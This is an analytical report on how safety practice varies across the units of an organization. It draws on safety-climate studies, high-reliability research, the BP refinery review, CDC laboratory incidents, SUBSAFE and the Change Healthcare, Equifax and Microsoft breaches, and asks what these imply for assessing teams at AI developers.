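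The data fit this account fairly well. Workers' view of top management predicted how safely they behaved, but not significantly once Zohar and Luria controlled for the supervisor's priorities. This counts against the idea that a written policy determines practice by itself. Top management could still matter, because groups in plants with more safety-minded management tended to have more safety-minded supervisors. The study was observational, so it can't rule out other causes.

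Detailed procedures may reduce the differences between groups within a plant. These differences were smaller in plants where workers described their jobs as more repetitive and more tightly specified, but the correlation was −0.24, which could easily be chance with only 36 plants. The differences were smallest where work was tightly specified and workers also agreed on top management's priorities, as one would expect if supervisors there had less room to improvise.

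One result suggests that the worst groups may be closer to the average than a bell curve implies. Among groups whose climate score differed from their plant's by at least one standard deviation, 84% scored higher. Zohar and Luria suggest that top managers tolerate supervisors who are stricter than the company more readily than those who are laxer. But the 84% figure is hard to reconcile with the averages in the same study, where workers rated supervisors at 3.37 and top management at 3.69, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

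### Whether a poor climate predicts harm

Differences in survey answers matter only if they correspond to differences in safety. Zohar (2000), in *A group-level model of safety climate*, tested this in 53 work groups at one manufacturing company. Groups whose answers showed a worse safety climate had more minor injuries that needed medical attention over the next five months, even after Zohar controlled for the risk of each group's work. This is close to the comparison an assessor of a single developer would want, since the groups shared an employer and the injuries came after the survey.

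*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of many studies and found a modest link between a group's shared safety climate and its injuries. A better climate correlated at −0.24 with later injuries across 11 samples. Earlier injuries correlated slightly more strongly with climate, at −0.29 across 10 samples, so accidents may damage a group's view of safety as much as a poor climate causes accidents. Results varied so much between studies that the plausible range for each relationship included zero.

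A low score can be a useful warning even if accidents caused it, because a unit with recent accidents deserves attention. But raising the score, for example with an awareness campaign, may not prevent any injuries. The warning also seems to become less useful over time, since Beus and colleagues found that climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over longer periods.

The evidence from hospitals is weaker. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute-care hospitals*, a systematic review of nine studies, found only limited links between the two when researchers compared nursing units. In three studies, a unit's safety culture had no significant relationship with patient falls. The two studies that compared individual nurses did find significant relationships, but they relied on the nurses' own impressions of how often patients were harmed,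 so a pessimistic nurse could rate both safety culture and patient outcomes poorly.

These modest correlations make climate surveys a poor way to find the single weakest unit. In the factory study, groups behaved safely 66% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If those percentages follow a bell curve, the worst of 20 groups would behave safely only about 42% of the time. But the correlation between a group's climate and its behavior was just 0.38, so the group with the lowest climate score out of 20 would, on average, behave safely about 57% of the time. That group would be worse than average but probably not the worst. The 42% is somewhat too low, because it treats differences between plants and chance variation between visits as real differences between groups, but the survey would still miss much of the gap between the average group and the worst one.

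Researchers can also calculate an ICC for incidents instead of opinions. *The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement*, a study of a Japanese university hospital, reports an ICC of about 16% between departments for incidents per staff member. This is close to the survey figures, but departments treat patients with very different risks, and a careful department may record more incidents because its staff report them more readily.

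### Applying the figures to an AI developer

These figures come from hospitals, care homes and factories, not AI developers, but they could serve as a first guess. With an ICC between 5% and 20%, the worst of 20 teams would score about 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations below the company average. The figures measure opinions about safety, and these studies provide no way to convert them into the chance that a team will lose a model's weights or run a model without monitoring.

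Safety practice may vary more between units of an AI developer than between wards of one hospital. Much of the work is new, so detailed procedures may not exist yet and team leads have to use their own judgment. Wards also have more in common than, say, a pretraining team and a contractor that grades answers. Shared computing systems could reduce the variation, though, by making some precautions automatic.

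Surveys may also work less well at AI developers. The same question can mean different things to a security engineer and a product manager, so their answers may differ even if their teams are equally safe. A careful team may rate itself harshly because it knows its own weaknesses. A group that runs hundreds of AI agents may have only two or three human members, and averaging their opinions won't reliably show what the agents do.

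Records of what each team did would give a more direct estimate than people's opinions. If a developer logs whether each training run had its monitor on and who launched it, an auditor could calculate how much of the variation lies between teams.

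## Learning from high-reliability organizations and accident inquiries

Some organizations have many separate teams doing dangerous work, yet go years with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s, Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying three of them: US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and a nuclear power plant. They called these *high-reliability organizations*. Part of their explanation concerns how such an organization keeps any one crew's safety practice from falling far below that of the others. Accident inquiries provide further evidence, because investigators sometimes compare the site that failed with others in the same organization.

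### How high-reliability organizations keep their crews alike

An aircraft carrier's crew changes constantly, so the ship is always training newcomers, and its drills teach every deck crew the same routines. The psychologist Karl Weick argued that shared training lets an organization leave decisions to the people on the spot. People who have learned the same assumptions tend to make similar choices without waiting for an order.

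Carriers also rely on redundancy. Several people with overlapping duties watch each landing, so if one makes a mistake, another can catch it. This partly replaces a central check, though the people checking work on the same deck as the people they check.

High-reliability organizations pay close attention to small failures. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the seaman received a commendation the next day. Where people expect reports to be treated this way, the reports will show that a crew is making many small mistakes before it has an accident.

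Weick and Sutcliffe also describe *deference to expertise*, meaning that in an emergency the decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. On a carrier, even a very junior sailor can stop a landing, which makes a badly led crew less dangerous.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) list further habits from this research. High-reliability organizations value maintenance as well as innovation, and they share responsibility for safety while making clear who decides. They investigate failures mainly to improve the system rather than to assign blame.

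The Berkeley researchers mostly watched and interviewed people. They didn't measure differences between crews the way the hospital and factory surveys did, so the claim that these habits keep practice consistent across crews is partly an inference.

### Objections and replies

Researchers studying high-reliability organizations chose ones with good safety records and looked for what they had in common, such as training and double-checking. Organizations with bad records may have done both just as much. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined America's nuclear forces, which looked highly reliable because they had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. He found a long series of close calls in the archives.

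One of them happened because of a difference between bases. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signaled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped the pilots in time.

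La Porte replied that he and his colleagues had described the habits needed to run such organizations and had never claimed that those habits would rule out accidents. His answer is fair, but it makes the theory less useful to an assessor, who can't conclude that a unit is safe just because it has the right habits.

The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a different objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984). When a system is *tightly coupled*, trouble spreads too fast for people to improvise, so they need to follow central rules. When its parts interact in complicated ways, only the people on the spot can work out what is happening, so they need freedom to act. Perrow thought an organization couldn't provide both central rules and freedom to act, and that systems with both features would have accidents sooner or later. The main reply is Weick's point about shared training, which seems most convincing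 for work that crews have practiced many times.

Perrow and the high-reliability researchers also disagree about whether extra safeguards catch errors or just add complexity. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, takes a position between them, which Kroll and colleagues adopt. She thinks a new control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model, but can make things worse if they add it without that analysis and then neglect it.

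Leveson objects that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it always meets its specification, but accidents can happen even when every part does. The same applies to teams. OpenAI's unmonitored model is an example if, as it appears, no team had broken the monitoring rule.

### BP's five refineries

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on March 23, 2005, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP commissioned an independent review at the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, and former Secretary of State James Baker chaired it. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) compared all five of BP's American refineries and left the causes of the explosion to others. It examined *process safety*, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions rather than slips and falls.

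The Panel visited the sites, interviewed staff and managers, and reviewed more than 340,000 pages of documents. In May 2006 it also surveyed the workforce, and 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors responded to 65 statements. For three of the statements, the table gives the percentage of employees in jobs close to the hazards who answered favorably.

| Refinery | The culture encourages people to raise concerns | Workers bother to report minor incidents | Short-term financial goals don't compromise process safety |
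|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 95% | 77% | 83% |
| Whiting | 87% | 62% | 69% |
| Carson | 86% | 54% | 80% |
| Texas City | 72% | 47% | 56% |
| Toledo | 67% | 56% | 54% |

The best and worst refineries are 28 to 30 percentage points apart on each question, but the refineries don't always rank in the same order. Carson did well on financial pressure but was second from the bottom on reporting. An assessor who asked only one of these questions could pick the wrong refinery as the weakest.

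The Panel thought that local history explained much of the difference. Cherry Point was fairly small and remote, and its workforce was stable and often knew each other outside work. Cherry Point and Carson had both belonged to another oil company, ARCO, and their good habits seemed to date from before BP bought them. Acquisitions alone don't explain the weak sites, since BP had owned Toledo, one of them, far longer than the other four refineries.

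Refinery averages also hid large differences between groups at the same site. At Cherry Point, 82% of operators disagreed that process safety came second to production in their work group, compared with 49% of maintenance technicians and 39% of contractors. Some of those who didn't disagree may have had no opinion. Managers tended to be the most positive. At Toledo, 54% of operators disagreed that management backed up its words on process safety with actions, compared with 12% of operations managers.

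Interviews suggested that practice varied within refineries because they lacked clear, enforced rules. Workers at Whiting said that nobody enforced a single procedure for locking off equipment before repairs, so each process unit used its own. At Texas City, some workers said that the safety policies were vague and that supervisors interpreted them differently from unit to unit and shift to shift. The Panel didn't measure how much this variation affected safety.

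BP's senior managers could not easily see any of this. Each refinery sent its data upward, but staff combined the figures before they formally reached the head of the refining and marketing business, which hid the results of individual refineries. BP had also treated declining injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable, but those rates mostly reflect accidents such as falls and could improve while the risk of an explosion grew.

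The Texas City disaster reflected an organization-wide weakness that was worse at some sites. Texas City was one of the two weakest refineries, but the Panel found that all five tolerated serious departures from safe practice. On average, 37% of employees in the jobs closest to the hazards said that workers sometimes worked around safety concerns instead of reporting them, and at Texas City 50% did. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* also attributes the disaster to failings throughout the company.

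The survey took place 14 months after the explosion, which may have lowered the scores at Texas City. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because earlier reviews had found serious problems there. The refinery's 2005 safety plan listed among its key risks that someone would be killed at the site in the next 12 to 18 months. Texas City's size may also help explain why the disaster happened there, since it had 44% of the workforce and therefore more chances for something to go wrong. Toledo scored lower on two of the three questions but had not had a disaster on that scale.

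The comparison is also relevant to Perrow's dilemma. BP gave refinery managers wide freedom without saying clearly what it expected of them on process safety, which resulted in both Cherry Point's strong safety culture and Toledo's weak one. Cherry Point's staff were proud of running their own affairs and sometimes hostile to safety programs from headquarters, which the Panel saw as a sign of overconfidence. A developer's best team could be similarly reluctant to let anyone check its work.

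### Anthrax and influenza at CDC

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, has many laboratories that develop their own procedures. That makes it a closer match for an AI developer than a refinery is.

CDC (2014) describes how one of its laboratories in Atlanta, which specialized in bioterrorism, nearly exposed colleagues to anthrax. On June 5, 2014, a scientist was preparing bacteria for a test that might identify them faster. The bacteria had to be dead before they left the high-containment laboratory. The scientist used a chemical treatment from another CDC laboratory, where it had worked on *Brucella*. But anthrax, unlike *Brucella*, forms spores, which are much harder to kill.

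The scientist put a little of each sample on a plate to see whether anything would grow. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, so the scientist moved the samples to laboratories with less protection. The other laboratory had recommended waiting 48 hours, though CDC wasn't sure that the extra day would have revealed the problem.

The scientist then tried to sterilize the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the sterilizer door and put them back in the incubator. Nobody would have discovered the mistake if the door had opened, but on June 13 a colleague found anthrax growing on one of the plates.

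Frieden, then CDC's director, told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the agency had recommended antibiotics to 81 staff. Nobody became ill. The samples that left the laboratory had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, while the material on the plate had spent ten minutes. When CDC later treated 50,000 spores for 24 hours, only four colonies grew.

This case illustrates Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety. The treatment was safe in the first laboratory but not in the second, because the bacteria were different. An assessor who only checked whether the two laboratories used the same method would have found very little difference between them.

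CDC attributed the 2014 incident to a series of failures by one laboratory, which had sent live anthrax to two outside laboratories in 2006. The laboratory then introduced new tests and required its lead scientist to sign off on transfers. But these rules covered samples of DNA, and the 2014 experiment used proteins. No written procedure covered the new work, no senior scientist had approved a plan for it, and the receiving laboratories didn't require written proof that samples were dead.

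The anthrax incident therefore resulted mostly from a missing rule, and poor supervision made it worse. The laboratory also should have submitted its plan for approval, so part of the cause may have been its failure to follow a practice that CDC's other laboratories followed. CDC's account doesn't establish this, because it doesn't compare the laboratories.

Other laboratories had also made mistakes. In 2006, one of them shipped samples containing live botulism bacteria. In early 2014, CDC's influenza laboratory accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with the dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to a laboratory at the Department of Agriculture. Staff there noticed something odd on May 23, but Frieden didn't hear about it for about six weeks, according to *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review*, from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota.

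In a later release, CDC said the influenza incident happened because a scientist had not followed established best practice, which looks like a local departure, and because the team had no approved protocol for its work. Staff also didn't fully understand when they had to report an incident, which contributed to the delay.

The incidents seem to reflect a weakness across the organization more than problems in a single laboratory. Frieden conceded that CDC had responded to each earlier incident without effectively addressing the broader pattern. In July 2014 the agency stopped all transfers of biological material out of its high-containment laboratories, then let them resume one laboratory at a time. OpenAI later stopped its research workloads and resumed them in a similar way.

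The CDC's own account was also incomplete. *U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling* (Begley and Morgan, 2014) reports that a second federal investigation found keys left in supposedly locked refrigerators that held anthrax, and disinfectants past their use-by dates. Nearly everything outsiders know about safety inside AI developers comes from the developers themselves, whose accounts are likely to have similar omissions.

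### One standard for submarines

The US Navy has tried to hold every unit to the same minimum standard. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program covering work that keeps water out of a submarine or helps it surface after flooding. The decision to create a common standard suggests that the Navy blamed the loss at least partly on a missing rule.

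SUBSAFE requires naval shipyards, private builders and suppliers to support each claim about their work with what the Navy calls *objective quality evidence*, such as the record of a measurement or test. Auditors check this evidence for each submarine before the Navy certifies it, and they separately audit the organizations that do the work. They can therefore discover a careless shipyard by auditing the shipyard itself or by checking the records of a submarine it worked on.

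Accounts differ on whether the loss of the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968 counts as a failure of SUBSAFE. Kroll and colleagues, citing Leveson, call it the only ship covered by SUBSAFE that the Navy has lost in an accident. They write that the Navy had cut safety-critical work from *Scorpion*'s overhaul to return it to service faster during the Cold War. In 2003, the Navy told Congress that it had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine and that *Scorpion* was not certified.

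If the Navy cut the overhaul to save time, leadership made the decision, so the weakness was organization-wide. If the standard didn't cover *Scorpion*, its case resembles the computing cluster that nobody connected to the scanner in the earlier 20-team example. On either account, the failure wasn't a local departure by a careless shipyard. Nobody has established why *Scorpion* sank, so it isn't clear that the full overhaul would have saved it.

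SUBSAFE's record is impressive, but submarine design and training also improved after 1963, so the record isn't due to the program alone. The program's narrow scope probably helped. Auditors can check a weld against a specification much more easily than whether a research team thinks carefully about risk.

### What writers on AI have taken from this work

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers put too much faith in better models, filters and test scores, when disasters usually come from the way parts, people and incentives interact. The title refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about car safety, and to AUC ("area under the curve"), a common measure of how well a model sorts things into categories.

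They draw six warnings from past disasters: organizations underestimate risk, reward the wrong things, rush constantly, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and push responsibility down to the people operating the system. In one of their examples, engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind this the *normalization of deviance*, in which people depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and they come to see the departure as normal. Asking a team's members about their safety practice might therefore not reveal that it is weak, because they may sincerely believe it is fine.

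If accidents come from interactions, ranking teams from best to worst may be the wrong approach. A developer might have no weak team and still have an accident because of how two good teams' work fits together. The anthrax incident partly supports this, since the danger arose when a method passed from one laboratory to another. But a more careful anthrax laboratory would have read the published research, which recommended filtering out the spores. Weak teams and bad handovers can both cause harm, so an assessor should look at what teams pass to each other as well as what each does alone.

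Kroll and colleagues also warn about safety paperwork that has no effect on decisions. They say there is little research on whether the popular ways of documenting AI models and datasets make anyone safer. This matters when comparing teams, because a developer could make them all look equally careful by giving them the same form to fill in. It would be more informative to ask when a team last delayed a run because of something it wrote on the form.

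Other researchers have applied STAMP, Leveson's method for analyzing accidents, to AI. An analyst draws the organization as a set of controllers, such as managers, teams and automated systems, and marks what each can make the others do and what information it gets back. The analyst then looks for ways a wrong or missing instruction could lead to harm. BP's merged refinery data would appear in such a diagram as missing feedback to senior managers. Kroll and colleagues consider the method promising but treat its usefulness for AI as an open question.

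The most relevant precedent for AI developers comes from software. Large internet companies keep their services running through *site reliability engineering*. Managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, known as its *error budget*. If the service exceeds the budget, delaying new features becomes acceptable. Executives can overrule the delay, but an override requires a written review. An AI developer could set limits on unmonitored runs in the same way, though an error budget assumes that some failures are tolerable, which isn't true of the theft of model weights.

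The evidence in *Unsafe at any AUC* has the opposite bias from the Berkeley studies because Kroll and colleagues mostly chose disasters and looked for what had gone wrong beforehand. Many organizations rush and dislike bad news without having a disaster, so the cases show that these conditions are dangerous but can't be used to estimate how much they raise the risk.

### Where the comparison breaks down

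Carrier crews repeat the same basic operations thousands of times, and a shipyard can use a specification for years. At an AI developer, a team may change its training code, tools and tests from one week to the next. Shared staff training produces less uniform behavior there, because people keep meeting situations it didn't cover. Kroll and colleagues point out that software companies keep services reliable while changing them constantly. But those companies can learn from outages that are frequent, visible and mostly reversible.

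AI developers have much less accident history than submarine fleets. If something has never happened in n independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its chance per trial is below 3/n. Suppose a developer has had 20 teams for three years without a catastrophe. That is 60 team-years, so the record rules out only a risk above about 5% per team per year. At 5% per team, the developer would have a 64% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next year. A fleet of 70 submarines that goes 40 years without a loss has 2,800 submarine-years, enough to rule out a risk above about 0.1% per submarine per year.

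The submarine calculation also assumes that the work stays similar enough for past years to be evidence about future ones. At an AI developer, three years without an accident on weaker models are weak evidence about the next year. Near misses are more common than catastrophes and would give an assessor more evidence, but only if the weakest teams report them. At BP, the refinery where an explosion had killed 15 people also had the fewest employees who thought that their colleagues reported minor incidents.

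## Reading security breach reports for the weak unit

An intruder needs only one way in, so the weakest-link rule, that one badly run unit can set the level of safety for a whole organization, should hold best for theft. Reports on large security breaches are therefore a likely place to see it. Official inquiries or company accounts exist for four such breaches: Change Healthcare in 2024, Equifax in 2017, and two intrusions at Microsoft, one discovered in 2023 and the other disclosed in January 2024. In each, the intruders exploited something that one part of the company had neglected. It is much harder to establish that the other parts were in better order, and at Equifax they weren't.

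### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought it in October 2022. On February 12, 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a Change remote-access portal. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told a Senate committee that the portal lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, such as a code sent to a phone.

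The committee then asked whether the lack of this safeguard on the server violated company policy or whether the policy exempted older servers. In *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*, Witty replied that UnitedHealth and Change both required the safeguard on external-facing applications, and that this was an old Change server. So one part of the company had not followed an existing rule.

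Nobody has fully explained why the gap went unnoticed. According to the security company Duo's news site, Witty said he had not known about it before the attack and wasn't aware of any audit that had flagged the server. UnitedHealth had been upgrading Change's older technology since the purchase, but CBS News quotes Witty as saying that this server lacked the safeguard "for some reason, which we continue to investigate." Five months after the first hearing, Senator Wyden (2024), who chaired the committee, wrote to Witty that some of the committee's questions still had no satisfactory answer.

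The intruders moved through Change's systems and copied data for nine days, then encrypted the systems and demanded a ransom. UnitedHealth cut its connections to Change's data centers and found no evidence that the attack had spread to the rest of the group. The attack spread much further inside Change. Healthcare Finance News reports that it hit both the main systems and the backups that were not in the cloud, but that the company could restore its cloud services quickly.

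By late April UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to doctors and hospitals in early payments and interest-free loans. That figure indicates the scale of the disruption, but most of the money was not a loss to the company. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* (2024) included an early estimate that the hack would reduce the year's profit by up to $1.6 billion. UnitedHealth later reported that the hack cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024 and affected about 190 million people.

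Of the four breaches, this one looks most like a local departure. The weak unit was a recent acquisition, the rule was clear, and the damage did not spread to the rest of the group. But UnitedHealth had owned Change for 16 months and evidently had not checked whether Change's external-facing servers met the policy. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned* blames UnitedHealth, not Change, for leaving one of its most critical systems without the safeguard. UnitedHealth's public answers did not include a count of the other servers that lacked it, at Change and in the rest of the group, which would do much to show whether the failure was local.

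### Equifax

Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, keeps records of people's debts and payments. In March 2017 the US government warned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a free software package for building websites. Equifax's policy gave staff 48 hours to fix critical flaws, and its security team emailed the warning to more than 400 people. A Senate investigation found that the list left out the developer who knew that Equifax's online dispute portal used Struts. The developer's manager was on the list but did not forward the email. Intruders entered through the portal in May and stayed until late July.

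An Equifax device that inspected network traffic could not read the portal's encrypted traffic because a security certificate had expired. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) says the certificate had been out of date for 19 months, while the Senate investigation says eight. Staff saw the suspicious traffic almost as soon as they renewed the certificate.

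Barriers between Equifax's databases should have limited the theft to the data the portal needed. *Data Protection* (2018), from GAO, Congress's audit office, lists poor separation of databases among four main factors in the breach. The other three were failures to identify the flaw, detect the intruders and govern data properly. The stolen records covered 148 million people, more than half of American adults. Under a settlement described by EPIC, a privacy group, Equifax agreed to pay up to $425 million to consumers and a civil fine of $100 million.

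Equifax's leaders first gave an explanation that points to a lapse in one part of the company. The company dismissed a manager for not forwarding the warning, and its former chief executive told Congress that one person had failed to pass on the instruction to fix the software.

Investigators who saw more of the company found wider problems. The House Oversight Committee's staff reviewed over 122,000 pages of documents and found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. An internal audit in 2015 had already found more than 8,500 known flaws that nobody had fixed on time. The House staff also found no clear lines of authority between the people who wrote security policy and those who ran the systems. The breach therefore mainly reflects an organization-wide weakness, and partly a missing rule, because responsibilities were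 unclear.

For an assessor, the change in the explanation of the Equifax breach matters as much as the breach's classification. If the inquiry had ended with the forgotten email, people would now often cite Equifax as an example of one careless employee undoing everyone else's work.

### Two intrusions at Microsoft

In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft and the US government link to China began reading email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Its targets included the US commerce secretary and ambassador to China. The fullest account of any of the four breaches is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up to investigate major cyber incidents.

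The intruders had a *signing key*, a secret code Microsoft uses to stamp the digital passes that let people into their accounts. Anyone with the key can forge passes, so companies replace their keys regularly. Microsoft had automated key replacement in its system for business accounts and planned to do the same in its separate system for personal accounts, but hadn't yet. Staff there replaced keys by hand, infrequently, and stopped altogether in 2021 after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage. They had no alerts to show them how old the keys were. The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021.

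This is a rare comparison between two parts of one company doing the same job, and one was clearly worse. The Board describes a plan that Microsoft never carried out and a temporary stop that nobody ended, but it doesn't describe a company rule that the personal-account system broke.

Exchange Online wrongly accepted a key for personal accounts as valid for government mailboxes. This happened because customers had asked for a single list of valid keys covering both systems, and Microsoft had not properly updated the software that distinguished the two kinds of key. Many applications, including some that Microsoft's partners had built, had the same defect because they used the same software.

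The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion in June, because it paid extra for detailed logs and its staff had written an alert, which they called "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had given false alarms before, but they investigated anyway. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and broke into accounts at 22 organizations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The Board does not estimate the financial cost.

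The other intrusion began in late November 2023, while the Board was working on its review. According to Microsoft, a Russian intelligence group it calls Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an old test account that had no multi-factor authentication. Test systems should have no route to executives' email, but an old test application had high-level access to the corporate network. The group used it to read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft noticed the intrusion on January 12, 2024, and disclosed two months later that the group had also reached source code and internal systems.

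Microsoft said that if the same team set up that test environment today, mandatory policy would ensure that it had multi-factor authentication. Most likely, the newer rule was never extended to older systems, so the failure was a missing rule. If other teams had updated their old test accounts to meet the new standard, it would be a local departure instead, but Microsoft didn't say whether they had.

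### The verdict on Microsoft's culture

The Board concluded that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate", which is the strongest evidence from the four breaches against the claim that the weakest team sets the level of safety. The Board gave seven reasons, and they involve too many parts of the company for a single team to have been responsible for them all. The people who managed keys let an old one stay valid, and those responsible for the shared software let it accept the wrong kind of key. In 2021, Microsoft let an engineer from a newly acquired company, Affirmed Networks, connect a laptop to its network that the same Chinese group had already compromised. Microsoft also left a mistaken explanation of the breach uncorrected for months.

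Other cloud companies had better protection against forged passes. After Chinese hackers broke into Google in 2009, Google rebuilt its identity system so that, wherever possible, it records each pass it issues and can reject any it didn't. A central check like this would probably have stopped the forged passes at Microsoft, however badly another team looked after its keys. The Board found that all the other major providers had reworked their systems with this kind of attack in mind, and that Microsoft had not made it enough of a priority. Senior management usually makes decisions about priorities on that scale.

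The verdict goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The Board did not survey Microsoft's teams or compare them with one another, as the Baker panel did with BP's refineries. It inferred a culture from the mistakes it found while investigating one intrusion, and it noted the Midnight Blizzard case without investigating it. One of its seven reasons, that so many people depend on Microsoft's products, is a reason to demand a higher standard but is not evidence of how low the standard was. The automated keys for business accounts also show that parts of the company were managing keys properly.

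Even so, the Board's reading seems closer to the truth than one that blames the team in charge of personal accounts. As the Board says, retiring the 2016 key on time would have stopped this intrusion. But it wouldn't have fixed the laptop, the missing logs or the old test account, and another group came in through the test account within months. When an organization has many weak points, fixing the one an intruder used makes it only slightly safer, as with the even company in the 20-unit example.

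The two readings also lead to different remedies. Someone who blamed one team would only automate that team's key replacement. The Board recommended that Microsoft consider giving security work priority over new cloud features throughout the company, and that its chief executive and directors personally lead the reform.

The Board could not find out how the key was stolen. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses and was still working through them nine months later. In September 2023 it had published a probable explanation, in which a system crash copied the key into a file that ended up on the corporate network. It soon realized it had no evidence that the key was in any such file, and told the Board so in November, but it corrected the public version only in March 2024, after repeated questions. Investigators therefore know which part of Microsoft kept an old key valid but not which part lost it,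 and the part that lost it may have been the weaker of the two.

### Sorting the four breaches

None of the four fits neatly into one category, but knowing a fairly simple fact about the rest of the company would make each classification more certain.

| Breach | Best fit | Also plausible | Fact that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Healthcare | Local departure | Organization-wide weakness | How many other external-facing servers lacked multi-factor authentication |
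| Equifax | Organization-wide weakness | Missing rule | How late each unit was in fixing known flaws |
| Exchange Online | Organization-wide weakness | Shared defect | How old the keys were in Microsoft's other systems |
| Midnight Blizzard | Missing rule | Local departure | How many other old test accounts had escaped the newer policy |

Each of these facts is a count by unit, which the companies could presumably have made from their own records. Investigators have less reason to count, because their job is to explain how the intruders got in, and the state of systems the intruders didn't use is mostly irrelevant to that.

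### Why a post-mortem nearly always finds a weak unit

Finding a serious lapse in one unit after a breach is much less informative than it seems. Suppose a company has 20 units, and each independently has a 10% chance of having a serious lapse. The chance that at least one unit has a lapse is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so an investigator could find a lapse in most such companies, whether or not they had been breached. Even if every breached company has a lapse, learning that a company has one makes a breach only about 1.14 times (1/0.88) as likely as before.

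The average company in this example has two units with lapses. If an intruder gets in through one, the report will describe that unit at length but may not mention the other, even though it was just as weak. Readers would then think the company had one bad unit and 19 good ones.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge what came before it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when asked to answer as if they hadn't known it. An investigator who knows that an old signing key led to a diplomatic embarrassment will probably find it hard to judge how alarming the key looked in 2021, when replacing keys by hand had just helped cause an outage.

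In the Exchange Online review, the Board lists several measures that would each have prevented or limited the intrusion: continuing to replace keys by hand, finishing the automation of that work, setting an alert for old keys, using software that rejected the wrong kind of key, and having a system to detect forged passes. Different people could have taken each of these measures, so even in hindsight, identifying the weakest link depends partly on which missing safeguard the reader considers most basic.

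Intruders also choose targets by value. The group that broke into Exchange Online could have opened almost any mailbox on the service, but it targeted people who dealt with China. A unit that holds little of value to intruders can be far more careless than the staff who managed Microsoft's keys, for years, without appearing in a breach report.

Breach reports also leave out the cases where central checks worked. Witty told the Senate that UnitedHealth repels an attempted intrusion every 70 seconds, or more than 450,000 a year. Some of those attempts may have reached a careless unit before a safeguard stopped them, but Congress doesn't hold hearings on failed attempts. Assessors who learn only from breaches will see weak units mainly where the checks around them failed, and will tend to overestimate how often a weak unit leads to a breach.

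### Comparing breached companies with others

The obvious remedy is to study organizations that weren't breached as well. The Senate's Equifax investigation did this on a small scale by asking the other two big credit bureaus, TransUnion and Experian, how they had handled the same Apache Struts warning. Both knew better than Equifax where they used the software, and both began fixing it promptly. Because all three companies had similar data and received the warning at about the same time, the comparison suggests that Equifax's failure was not simply normal for the industry. But three companies are too few to show which of their many differences mattered.

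The Board's comparison of cloud companies is larger but less fair. The Board collected good practices from all the major American providers and recommended the whole set. It says at least one major provider used each practice, which leaves open whether any used them all. Almost any company will look deficient when compared with the best practices of several competitors at once. Google is also an odd example of an unbreached company, since it rebuilt its defenses because of a breach.

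Statistical studies use many more organizations. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues measured 258 features of organizations' networks from outside, such as badly configured servers and signs of infected machines. They trained a model on organizations with and without reported incidents, and it correctly flagged about 90% of the victims while wrongly flagging about 10% of the others. Visible carelessness evidently goes along with breaches. But breaches are uncommon. If one organization in 100 has a reported breach in a year, only about 8% of those the model flags will have one. A company could therefore be as careless as the victims and still have no reported breach that year.

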